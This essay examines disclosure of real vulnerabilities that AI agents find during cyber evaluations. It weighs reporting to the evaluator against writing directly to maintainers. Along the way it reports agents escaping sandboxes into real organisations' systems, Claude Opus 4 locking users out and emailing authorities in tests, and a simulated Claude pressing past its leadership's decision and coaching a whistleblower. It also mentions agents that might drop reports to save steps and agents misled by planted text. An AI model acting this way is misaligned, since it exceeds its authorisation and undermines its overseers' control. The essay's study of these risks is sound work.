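# When an AI agent under test finds a real vulnerability, whom should it tell?

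## What an agent can find during a test, and who could be told

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it carry out tasks with many steps. AI developers, their contractors and public institutes test agents for hacking skill because an agent that can break into computers is useful to both defenders and attackers. The organisation that runs the test is the evaluator, and the agent being tested is the evaluated agent. The tasks involve vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what a system's owner did not permit. Most of the vulnerabilities in a test are old ones or ones the evaluator planted, but sometimes an agent finds a real one that has not been fixed.

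Two sets of rules then conflict. Under security practice, anyone who finds a flaw should promptly report it to the maintainer, the person or company able to fix the affected software. But the agent under test works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems, and it may not contact anything outside. The evaluator enforces this isolation rule by technical means. Writing to the maintainer would break the rule, but doing nothing would leave the software's users exposed to a flaw that someone else may soon find.

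The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people who find software flaws work with software companies. Its *Disclosure Choices* treats disclosure as two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what to do with the knowledge, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing, and nobody". For an agent under test, the answer to the second question depends on exactly what it has found, which is largely determined by the design of the test.

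### How a cyber evaluation works

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The text proves that the agent succeeded, so a program can score the task. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists Cybench, a well-known set of 40 such tasks.

Capture-the-flag systems are small and artificial, so evaluators who want to know how agents handle real code use real programs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 tasks built from vulnerabilities that Google's automated bug-hunting service had found in 188 software projects and that developers had since fixed. The agent receives a short description of the flaw and the source code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines. It must write a proof of concept, here an input that triggers the flaw. It can try inputs on the unfixed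 program inside an isolated container, see whether the program crashes, and revise.

The evaluator then runs the final input against the program as it was before and after the fix. If only the older version crashes, the agent has reproduced the flaw in the description. If the fixed version also crashes, the agent has found something else, perhaps a second flaw or a gap in the fix. Wang and colleagues counted both outcomes as successes. Some of the agents' inputs also crashed the latest releases, and by checking those crashes by hand the researchers identified 15 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the maintainer) and two flaws that were public but still unpatched. The agents found these even though the best of them reproduced only 11.9% of the target flaws, a 2025 figure that is long out of date. By July 2026, Siddik had listed a model that built working attacks, which is harder than causing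 a crash, for 157 of the 898 flaws in a newer benchmark.

In CyberGym's main task, the agent could run only the old, unfixed program. It could not test whether its input also crashed the current release, so it had little way of knowing that it had found anything new. The researchers running the evaluation knew because they made an extra check, so only they were in a position to tell anyone.

A developer may also switch off some of a model's safeguards to test its full ability. A model on public sale usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block help with hacking, and its training may also make it hesitate. Both can hide what the model can do. Wang and colleagues saw a mild case of this in OpenAI's o4-mini, which did poorly on their tasks despite its strength in coding because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. They thought safety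 training was the likely cause. To learn what a model could do for an attacker who had bypassed the safeguards, an evaluator has to test it without them. Siddik recounts that OpenAI did this in 2026, running its test of maximum cyber ability without the production classifiers and with restricted network access.

The agent in such a test is therefore at its most capable and least restrained, and the sandbox has to contain it without help from the classifiers. Siddik concludes that before the run, the evaluator should settle the objective, the scope (which systems and actions are authorised), and every tool, password and route out of the environment. The evaluator should also settle who may pause the run and who is responsible for notifying others. If those last two questions are left open, the evaluator will have to answer them during an incident.

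### Four kinds of finding

Most often the agent finds the planted or historical flaw that the evaluator meant it to find, and its report is its answer to the task. The evaluator could repair the test system but has no reason to. A flaw planted in an artificial system endangers nobody, but a historical flaw may still put some users at risk if the fix hasn't reached them. Willis (2025), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has repaired a component but the companies that build it into their own products have not yet adopted the repair. Even then, the maintainer already knows about the flaw and would learn nothing new from an agent's warning.

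The CyberGym zero-days, by contrast, were unknown flaws in real software that the evaluator was using as test material. Only the maintainer can fix such a flaw for everyone, although outsiders can propose a fix if the software is open source. The evaluator may be the only organisation that knows about the flaw, but everyone who runs the software is at risk until it is fixed, because someone hostile could find it independently. In *Policy and Disclosure*, the announcement of Project Zero's current rules, Silvanovich (2026) argues that language models have made this more likely. Evaluators have particular reason to take this seriously, because if one copy of a model found a flaw in a test, another copy working for somebody else could presumably find it too.

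A third possibility is a flaw in the sandbox or in a service that supports it, such as the logging system or the scoring program. This puts the evaluator at risk first, along with anyone whose systems an escaping agent could reach, and the test results lose their value if the agent can tamper with them. The evaluator can usually close the hole in its own set-up quickly, if only by stopping the run. But evaluators build sandboxes from commercial and open-source components, and if the flaw is in one of those, everyone else who uses the component has it too, and its maintainer has to make the lasting repair. Unlike the other findings, this is one the agent itself could use. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an evaluation had got past the limits of its environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

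Finally, the agent may find a flaw in a live system outside the test, such as a company's website or customer database. The system's owner can take it offline or change its settings, but if the flaw is in a product the owner bought, its maintainer has to repair it. The people at risk are the owner and everyone whose data the system holds. The agent may already have done some of the damage. A disclosure policy normally tells human researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm that it exists, whereas an agent looking for a flag has a strong incentive to continue. Anthropic reported three incidents in 2026 in which models working in a contractor's capture-the-flag environment reached the internet and accessed real organisations' systems, although the prompt had described the setting as an offline simulation. The owner of a system accessed this way needs to be told about both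 the flaw and the intrusion. News of the intrusion is more urgent, because the owner needs to search the logs and perhaps warn customers, and an ordinary vulnerability report would not include it.

### Who could be told

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) distinguishes the finder, who identifies a flaw, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor (CERT/CC's term for the maintainer). The two are often the same person but don't have to be, so existing practice already allows for an agent to find a flaw and a human to report it.

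The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, does not make clear whether an AI agent can be a reporter. It defines a reporter as an "individual or organization" that notifies a vendor or coordinator, and attaches no special requirements to the role, so hobbyists and ordinary users qualify (ISO/IEC, 2020). Software is neither an individual nor an organisation, but the text dates from 2018, and its drafters are unlikely to have had AI agents in mind. In October 2025 ISO/IEC registered a project to revise the standard. The draft scope widens its audience from vendors to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", but it is still unclear whether that includes agents.

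An agent under test could report a vulnerability to more parties than a finder could in ordinary disclosure, because the evaluator and the agent's developer are intermediaries between the agent and everyone else.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Stop the run, repair the sandbox, check the finding, pass it on | Cannot repair other people's software for their users |
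| Developer's security team | Check other runs of the same model, handle contact with outsiders | Same limit; may learn late if a contractor runs the test |
| Maintainer | Write and release a fix | Cannot make every user install it |
| System owner | Take the system offline, install the fix, look for intruders | Depends on the maintainer when the flaw is in a purchased product |
| National coordinator | Find the right contact, bring several maintainers together, publish | Does not write the fix; may decline the case |
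| Public | Users can protect themselves or switch products | Attackers read the same notice |
| Other agents | Avoid repeating the work, help to check the finding | Can seldom fix anything, and may exploit the flaw |

National coordinators are public or semi-public bodies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. They are most useful when a flaw affects many products at once or when a maintainer does not answer. CERT/CC, which is based at a university, does similar work. Its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and lack of time among the reasons for declining a valid report, so an evaluator or agent that sends everything to a coordinator cannot be sure of getting help.

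Maintainers' contact details are becoming easier to find. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, published in July 2026 by CISA, the US National Security Agency and three foreign counterparts, recommends that software suppliers put a file called security.txt on their websites, giving the contact for security reports in a format that both people and programs can read. It also suggests that suppliers consider accepting anonymous reports. An agent with network access could easily follow such instructions, but in most tests the isolation rule prevents it from doing so.

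Telling everyone in the table at once would be a poor solution. CISA and its partners warn that a secret is more likely to leak, even by accident, when many people know it, because any of them can publish it. The order also matters, because publication can't be undone, while a report to one recipient can be passed on to others later.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainer privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. The private report should at least summarise the flaw or include a proof of concept, and ideally also assess the likely damage. CISA and its partners advise suppliers to respond within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to keep these reports separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally reveal the details.

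The maintainer then has to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. If it is real, the maintainer develops a fix, or a temporary measure such as a change of settings. It is good practice to send this to the reporter to check that it works. The flaw also receives an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many large suppliers can issue these identifiers for their own products, and a coordinator can step in where the supplier cannot. The last step before users install the fix is to publish an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The advisory matters because installing updates takes effort, and as CERT/CC note, people often put it off until they know that there is a vulnerability.

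The reporter has work to do through much of this. Maintainers ask questions, fail to reproduce the problem, send a trial fix, and propose a date. The exchange can run for weeks, but an evaluated agent's run usually ends much sooner, and the agent cannot answer emails after that. Whoever makes the first contact, a person or organisation has to be available to handle the rest of the exchange.

This procedure is a compromise between two older practices, silence and full disclosure. Some vendors preferred silence because it protected trade secrets and reputations, and some finders hoped that attackers would not discover flaws nobody talked about. CERT/CC point out that the results of silence are hard to study because the flaws are hidden. Full disclosure meant publishing every detail, sometimes including a working attack and sometimes without warning the vendor. Its defenders believed that it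 served the greater good because customers could protect themselves and demand action, but it also gave attackers the same details. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites earlier research at Carnegie Mellon which found that neither extreme was best for society.

CERT/CC adopted its own compromise in October 2000, when it undertook to publish vulnerabilities on a fixed schedule, as Route Fifty reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (2000). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC still makes a flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, but it can move the date if the flaw is under active attack or requires changes that are unusually hard to make. CERT/CC justifies the policy partly by arguing that, without a responsible route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel they can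 only get a vendor to act by releasing the details themselves. A deadline gives them a better option, and it gives the vendor time before publication without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Google Project Zero's disclosure deadline has influenced the industry more than any other. Since 2021, vendors have had 90 days to release a fix, and if they meet the deadline, Project Zero withholds the details for another 30 days so that users can install the fix. In July 2025 the team added an early notice, published within about a week of each report. It gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists, for example, a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

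On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich announced a simpler rule, "Full 90". Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the vendor has done. A fix released on day 83 used to delay publication until day 113, but now the details come out on day 90, a week after the fix. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Three exceptions remain: flaws that attackers are already using, for which Google has a separate policy; flaws that others have already made public; and cases where the vendor asks for publication.

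Silvanovich's reasons all concern AI. Attackers find flaws faster, so each day of secrecy protects users less than it did. They can also work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so the extra 30 days give less protection than they seem to. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate over individually. The vendors it consulted objected that an abrupt cut would expose users while companies were still improving their processes, and that some might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero partly accepted this and phased the change in over more than a year. The objection is especially strong for small open-source projects, which may have no paid staff to meet any deadline. A shorter period relies on pressure to produce faster repairs, and there will be no evidence on whether it does until after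 February.

When a test turns up a flaw, the starting point of these deadlines matters as much as their length. CERT/CC and Project Zero both count from the report, so the deadline doesn't start while a finding sits unread in an evaluator's logs. If an evaluator takes 30 days to notice and report a zero-day, the delay adds a third to a 90-day period of exposure and doubles a 30-day one.

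## The view that the agent should tell its evaluator and leave disclosure to people

One view is that an agent under test should tell only its evaluator about a real vulnerability. The agent describes what it found, stays inside the sandbox, and leaves people to decide whether to tell the maintainer, a coordinator or the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both handle the flaws their models find in roughly this way, although neither seems to have published a rule for agents under test. The extra step between the agent and the maintainer takes time, but people who favour this approach think the added accuracy and control are worth the delay.

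### Why a person should make the report

The best evidence that findings need checking comes from CyberGym. In the 2025 version of the study, Wang and colleagues collected 540 inputs from 54 projects that still crashed a program after its developers had fixed the original flaw. Each looked like a possible new vulnerability. Only 32 still caused a crash in the latest releases, and when the researchers analyzed those 32 manually, they found nine separate flaws in six projects. They also gave an agent the current releases of 431 projects to search, without a particular target, and it found 16 crashes and eight flaws. The 15 zero-days were among the 17 flaws found in total.

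If the agents had written to a maintainer about each of the 540 crashes, 508 of the messages would have described a crash that no longer happened in the current release. The other 32 would have reported each real flaw between three and four times on average. Small open-source projects with no paid staff would have had to sort through the messages.

This part of the case will probably weaken as agents improve. A script can run an input against the latest release, and so could an agent with a copy of it. Today's agents could probably do much of the manual analysis too.

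Better agents would still lack information that only the evaluator has. The evaluator knows which flaws it planted, whether it altered the library for the test, whether another run produced the same crash, and whether its staff are already talking to the maintainer. The agent usually sees only the task files. It could analyse the code correctly and still send a real maintainer a false report, because the flaw existed only in the evaluator's altered copy.

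VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* quotes Anthropic's account of its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. In scenarios where users were doing something seriously wrong, and the model had access to a command line and a prompt urging it to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic worried that the model might do the same on incomplete or misleading information. A mistaken vulnerability report does less harm because it accuses nobody of a crime, but the agent would be acting on the same kind of partial knowledge.

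The agent may also lack the authority to decide on disclosure, since an evaluator that has authorised it to attack a test system has not authorised it to correspond with software companies. An exception to the isolation rule for real vulnerabilities would be hard to keep narrow, because the agent itself would judge when it applied. An agent that was mistaken, or misled by text an attacker had planted in the software under test, would use the exception too, so the rule would protect least when the agent's beliefs were wrong.

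Somebody also has to be accountable for the report. If it is wrong, the maintainer may lose days of work, and if it leaks, attackers learn of the flaw. A security engineer can correct an error and face consequences for a careless one, but an agent whose run has ended can do neither. Telling the evaluator first also leaves people free to notify others later.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI undertake to do

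This view assumes the evaluator will pass the finding on. Both companies have published what they intend to do with flaws their models find.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI and includes a candidate patch when it has one. Before sending a project a large batch of findings, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out, if sooner. The target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Earlier reports keep the previous 90-day deadline.

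The change is oddly abrupt. If Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 31 December 2026, the maintainer has until 31 March, but if it sends the same report a day later, the target date is 31 January. Anthropic will also reach a 30-day deadline a year before Google's Project Zero does. But once a patch exists, Anthropic generally still waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, a protection that Project Zero has just dropped. Silvanovich's case against Project Zero's extra 30 days also applies to this wait. Anthropic may shorten it if early publication would help defenders against attacks already under way.

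OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has a similar human check. A security engineer reviews every report of a flaw found by an automated system, and a second engineer reviews reports of flaws found by an engineer. A program manager keeps the records and deals with the vendor. The main difference is that OpenAI sets no publication deadline and usually waits for the vendor's consent.

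| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| If the maintainer does not answer | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days and publish at the deadline | May inform a coordinator, a government agency or the public; no set date |
| If the maintainer needs longer | May add 14 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw | No deadline to extend |
| If the two disagree on severity | Generally accepts the maintainer's view | May publish |
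| Credit | Labels the finding as AI-discovered | May name the person, system or agent that found it |

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains why the company left the timing of disclosure open. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair and need closer work with maintainers. Silvanovich expected much the same but concluded that deadlines should shrink. OpenAI was mainly concerned with how long repairs take, while Silvanovich was mainly concerned with how soon an attacker will find the same flaw. Both concerns have grown since OpenAI wrote in June 2025, so the rise in AI discoveries does not by itself settle which policy is better.

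These policies are instructions for company staff, not for an agent under test, which would normally have neither document. They also leave out some findings that a test can produce. Anthropic's policy covers open-source software and closed-source software that the company has permission to research, so it seems to exclude a flaw in a stranger's live website, reached by accident during a test. The policy applies to flaws that Anthropic discovers, and it is unclear whether that includes a flaw Claude finds while a contractor or a public institute is running the test.

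The commitments are loose even for the companies. Anthropic mostly describes what it aims to do, and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from its policy and warns that nobody should rely on it. Pacing the reports leaves another gap, because no deadline runs while a confirmed flaw is waiting to be reported.

### What the developers tell their models

Instructions addressed to the models themselves are found in broader documents about how developers want them to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. If Claude disagrees with an instruction or is worried by what it sees, it may raise the concern in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to continue. It may also use a reporting channel that someone with the proper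 authority has opened to it. Otherwise it should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do.

Askell and colleagues accept that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe human misconduct to an outside body once it had exhausted its other options. But they ask Claude to rule this out for now, because its judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no established way of handling unauthorised reports from an AI. They acknowledge that an exemplary human professional might act differently.

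A bug in a library usually doesn't involve misconduct, so the passage on whistleblowing does not strictly cover it. The concerns about judgement and mistakes still apply, but the concern about society's readiness applies less well, because maintainers publish contact addresses for security reports and coordinators accept reports from strangers. For an agent under test, the stronger reason not to write to a maintainer is the ordinary requirement to stay in scope.

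Askell and colleagues want Claude to tell the people it works for, without being asked, about any rogue behaviour by itself or another AI. An agent that found a flaw by leaving its sandbox would therefore have to report that it had left, however the flaw itself was handled.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In last year's version, OpenAI (2025) put its own rules first in a chain of command, followed by the instructions of the developer who built the application and then those of the user. Text that the model read through its tools had no authority unless someone higher in the chain granted it. So if an agent found a security.txt file asking people who find vulnerabilities to email a certain address, it could quote the address in its report to the evaluator, but the file would not authorise it to send the email. OpenAI also gave sending an email as an example of an action that may be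 irreversible and so needs extra care.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. A new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. They must also flag any evidence that oversight has broken down and any decision they disagree with. OpenAI also added that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly in some other way, which would rule out asking a less confined agent to send the email.

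Under the revision, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary, even when the task looks like an evaluation or someone has described it as one. This is probably the closest the revision comes to an instruction for an agent under test. It gives the agent a strong reason to leave outside systems alone but doesn't specify whom to inform about a flaw. Mowshowitz thought it strange to mention only side effects, since the direct effects of an action must be real too. He also regretted that OpenAI had made its general principle on controlling side effects, previously a fixed rule, one that users can override, so an evaluator could loosen it in a prompt.

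Anthropic's case against unauthorised reporting depends on how good Claude's judgement is now and on what institutions exist now, so it would weaken if either improved. OpenAI's reason would still apply to a more capable model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. They should follow the chain of command even if some people would disagree with the result in a particular case, because OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

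Neither company guarantees that its models will behave as described. OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report on the revision. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

### From a crash to a published fix

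Suppose that an evaluator gives an agent an old version of a real open-source image library and a description of a flaw in its animation code. The agent's fourth input crashes the program, but in the part that reads colour profiles. A later input triggers the assigned flaw, and the agent has its answer. It should then send the evaluator a separate note, through a reporting channel if there is one and in its final answer if there is not:

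> I may have found a second vulnerability, separate from the assigned one. Input 4 crashed the supplied program in the colour-profile code in all three runs. The crash looks like a read past the end of a buffer. I could not test the current release or search for existing reports, so I do not know whether this flaw is new or already fixed. The input is saved with the files from this run. I have not contacted anyone or tried to turn the crash into an attack. Could you run the input on the current release and, if it still crashes, tell the maintainers privately?

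In the note, the agent separates what it observed from what it is guessing and gives enough detail for a person to repeat the test. It also states what it did not do, which the evaluator would otherwise have to work out from the logs.

An engineer working for the evaluator reads the note and restricts access to the run's files, which now include an input that crashes real software. She confirms that the input still crashes the current release and finds no matching entry in the CVE catalogue or the project's bug list. She then checks whether her employer uses the library, as OpenAI's disclosure team does in such cases. A colleague reproduces her result. The two write to the project's private security address, say that an AI agent found the flaw, attach the input, and offer to help with a fix. From then on, the engineer answers the maintainer's questions.

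If Anthropic were the evaluator and reported a high-severity flaw to the maintainer on 1 February 2027, it would aim to bring in an outside coordinator unless the maintainer replied by 16 February. It would aim to publish on 3 March, or on 17 March if the maintainer was making progress and asked for an extension. If the maintainer released a fix on 20 February, Anthropic could announce the flaw then and would normally hold back the full technical details until 22 March. OpenAI would not set any dates if it reported the same flaw.

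Wang and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. By the time they presented CyberGym at a 2026 conference, they had found ten zero-days by accident, while agents were trying to reproduce other flaws, and 25 more by open-ended search. They count 34 in all, so one may have been found both ways. The researchers reported every one to the project concerned, so no agent had to contact anyone. In the 2025 version of the paper, they promised to withhold the crashing inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. By the time of the conference paper, developers had patched ten of the flaws, and four had CVE identifiers.

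### If the evaluator prefers to stay silent

Wang and colleagues had good reason to report what they found, since zero-days make a paper more impressive, and they put the total in their abstract. Other evaluators may have reasons to keep quiet. Checking and reporting flaws takes staff time. A report may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and if the flaw is in the sandbox, it may show that the evaluator contained its agents badly. A public institute might work closely with an intelligence agency that would rather use a flaw than see it fixed.

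Published deadlines don't solve this, because they start only when someone reports the vulnerability. Starting the deadline when the agent files its note would help, as would copying the note to someone outside the evaluation team, such as the developer's security staff when a contractor runs the test. Neither Anthropic's disclosure policy nor OpenAI's includes such a rule.

Employees could object if their managers ignored a finding. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers contractors as well as employees, and applies to good-faith concerns that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include unsafe model behaviour and inadequate safeguards. An unreported flaw in someone else's library fits this definition awkwardly. An employee reporting it would have to argue that the danger came from OpenAI's technology, perhaps because other copies of the model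 could find the same flaw for an attacker.

The agent could also keep raising its concern with the people it works for. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude warned Anthropic's leaders that a model they planned to launch appeared to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude persisted, helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up, and coached her on how to blow the whistle.

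Someone who wants disclosure left to people could find this reassuring, since a person would decide whether to go outside the company. But the lead researcher thought the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. That concern is understandable, because an agent that coaches staff to resist a decision does far more than tell its evaluator and leave the rest to people.

People who hold this view have to accept that if the evaluator ignores the note and no employee objects, the flaw goes unreported and the software's users remain exposed. Their best defence is that an agent usually can't tell why its evaluator is silent. The evaluator may be hiding a serious flaw, or it may have tried the input on the current release and found that it no longer crashes anything, as Wang and colleagues did with 508 of their 540 inputs. An agent allowed to bypass a silent evaluator would do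 so in both cases, and the CyberGym figures suggest that the harmless case could be much more common.

### If the agent has no way to report

An agent can tell its evaluator only if someone will read the message. In CyberGym, a program scores the agent's work, and nobody has to read anything else the agent wrote.

A change in the scoring has made accidental discoveries easier to miss. In the 2026 version, an input that also crashes the fixed program no longer counts as a success, even if it exposes a new flaw. The researchers examined such inputs anyway. But developers have since used CyberGym to test models including Claude, Kimi and GLM, and a team that only wants a score has little reason to look through the failures.

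The agent may have little reason to write a note. In one of the 2025 experiments, the researchers limited each run to 100 steps, and nearly half of the runs ended close to that limit without success. Under such a limit, describing an unrelated crash uses a step the agent could have used on the task, so an agent trained to score well might learn to leave the note out.

The evaluator can fix most of this before the run. It can provide a reporting tool that works from inside the sandbox and doesn't use up the agent's steps, and it can assign someone to read the reports. Experiments are needed to show whether agents will use such a tool. The evaluator can also automatically test every unexplained crash against the current release, which would catch flaws like those found by accident in CyberGym even if the agent reported nothing. The maintainer may still not hear quickly, because a finding can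 wait in the evaluator's queue.

If the evaluator has provided no channel for reporting a vulnerability, the agent should put the finding in its final answer and not try to disclose it any other way, even though nobody may read that answer. On this view, the evaluator is at fault if the finding goes unread, because it gave an agent real software to attack and didn't arrange to learn what the agent found.

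## The view that the agent should warn the affected maintainer itself

The opposing view is that the agent should write privately to the maintainer, at the address the maintainer publishes for security reports, and tell its evaluator that it has done so. Otherwise, if nobody reads the agent's final answer, the software's users stay exposed, even though the evaluator is at fault.

Hardly anyone seems to have argued that an agent inside a sealed test should warn the maintainer itself. The nearest proposals concern agents doing ordinary work. In one design programmers have discussed, an AI company would run a monitor alongside its coding agents. When an agent found an apparent flaw in somebody's software, the monitor would open a separate session, write up the finding and send it to the maintainer, even if the agent's user did not plan to report it.

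A small service of this kind already exists. In *AI Agents Are Finding Bugs in Your Tools*, Vilius complains that agents' findings disappear into their logs, and describes a home-made alternative. Agents submit their findings to the service, which matches each one to a vendor by the tool's name and emails the vendor within minutes, without a person checking the message first.

### The duty to warn

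Security professionals already accept something like a duty to warn, as the codes of conduct collected in CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations* show. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, expects members who learn of a vulnerability to work with everyone affected to fix it and limit the harm. System administrators who follow the Usenix code promise "to disclose promptly factors that might pose unexamined risks or dangers". Both duties apply even to people who find a flaw by accident. A researcher who notices a flaw in a library while working on something else, and reports it, can expect thanks and often a credit in the advisory.

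Under the FIRST code, though, members should cooperate with several parties, including coordinators, so the finder does not have to contact the vendor personally. The codes therefore support a prompt warning, whoever sends it. The case for a warning from the agent depends on how much longer the evaluator would take to send one, and on what attackers could do in the meantime.

Silvanovich's point that language models make independent discovery more likely has some support from open-source developers. In April 2026, contributors to an open-source security mailing list discussed whether to treat any flaw found by a language model as public knowledge. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, supported the idea from experience at the software company Red Hat. Several groups were reporting the same flaw during its embargo, when everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret. If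 well-meaning researchers keep finding the same flaws within weeks, criminals presumably find some of them too.

A simple model can estimate the risk of delay. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at random, after *T* days on average. The chance that someone finds it during a delay of *d* days is then 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). For a finding that waits two weeks in the evaluator's queue, that chance is 14% if *T* is 90 days and 37% if *T* is 30 days. Nobody knows the value of *T* for flaws found in tests, and many of the people who rediscovered a flaw would do no harm with it. But even with *T* at 30 days, the chance is only about 3% for a one-day delay. The argument from delay is therefore much stronger against an evaluator that takes weeks than against one that reads its agents' notes every morning.

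An agent also lacks the usual excuse for silence. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether speaking out can be a duty, given that employers often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers and some go to prison. An agent has no career to lose, but that personal risk also makes people careful, since someone who could lose a job over a report has good reason to check it first. When an agent is wrong, the maintainer and whoever ran the agent bear the consequences.

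### Floods of false reports

The monitor design would send many worthless reports to popular projects. If someone who wanted an impressive discovery for a CV ran agents on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, with one agent for each file, each supposed vulnerability would trigger a report. The project would receive dozens of worthless messages, although the person never meant to send any.

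Curl's recent history supports both sides. In January 2026 the project cancelled its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, because of a flood of AI-generated spam. But AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with its own AI system, had reported five genuine vulnerabilities to curl and found all 12 zero-days that the cryptography project OpenSSL had just announced, according to the company's account in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. By May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was receiving many more reports than before, but he wrote that their quality was "way higher than ever" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

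The typical fault in vulnerability reports has also changed. *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* reports that exaggerated severity of real flaws is now a bigger problem than invented flaws at the best-defended projects. Many of the people who send these reports act in good faith but disagree with the maintainer about what the software is supposed to protect against. An agent can make the same mistake even when it tests its work carefully. It may misunderstand what a program's option is meant to guarantee, then write a demonstration that successfully "defeats" the option.

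Defenders of direct reporting answer that good filtering would solve most of this problem. Several teams that search for flaws with AI already remove duplicates and false alarms before they write to anyone. The bug-bounty platform HackerOne scores researchers based on their share of valid reports, and projects can turn away researchers whose scores are too low.

Neither remedy works well for an agent under test. It often has no copy of the current release to check against, and it has no reputation because each run starts from nothing. The evaluator could let the agent report under the evaluator's name and score, but would then want to check each report before it went out. Answering the flood objection therefore still calls for a human check, or at least an automated one that the evaluator controls.

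### Criminals who imitate the messages

A maintainer will probably delete an email from a stranger that asks them to run an attached script, but would find the same email much more persuasive if it came from an AI company's security address. If maintainers got used to such messages, criminals would have a reason to forge them, or to trick an agent into passing on a harmful file under its company's name. They would have a lot to gain, since anyone who controls the computer of a popular project's developer may be able to tamper with software that millions of people install.

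Maintainers can reduce this risk by not running anything they are sent. A written explanation with the file name and line number is often enough for someone who knows the code. Some recipients value an attached demonstration as a sign that the sender has done the work, but never run it. Digital signatures would help against forgery, but not against a genuine agent that an attacker had misled, because its signature would be valid.

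### Leaks before a fix

More people would learn of a flaw before anyone had fixed it, and attackers can now work from very little information. Anil Madhavapeddy, a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, described one case in August 2026. As Willison relates, somebody's automated tools were probing Madhavapeddy's website for a flaw about ten minutes after he and his colleagues shared the security patch for discussion. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk gave three leading models a published code change that quietly repaired a vulnerability. All three identified it as a security fix. When given only the changed lines, one model rated this as certain, one as probable and one as unlikely. Each model had a single attempt, and there was no comparison with harmless changes, so the experiment shows only that such recognition is possible.

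The disclosure of two flaws in the web programming language PHP went worse in October. The security firm Wiz Research had found the first flaw in August with the help of AI models and planned a coordinated disclosure. News of the flaws leaked, and another firm that had reported them then published a demonstration video by mistake, according to an account quoted by Willison. Copies spread after the firm deleted the video, and outsiders built working attacks sooner as a result. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) adds that Amazon's cloud division saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the public disclosure but could not tell whether any had succeeded on real systems.

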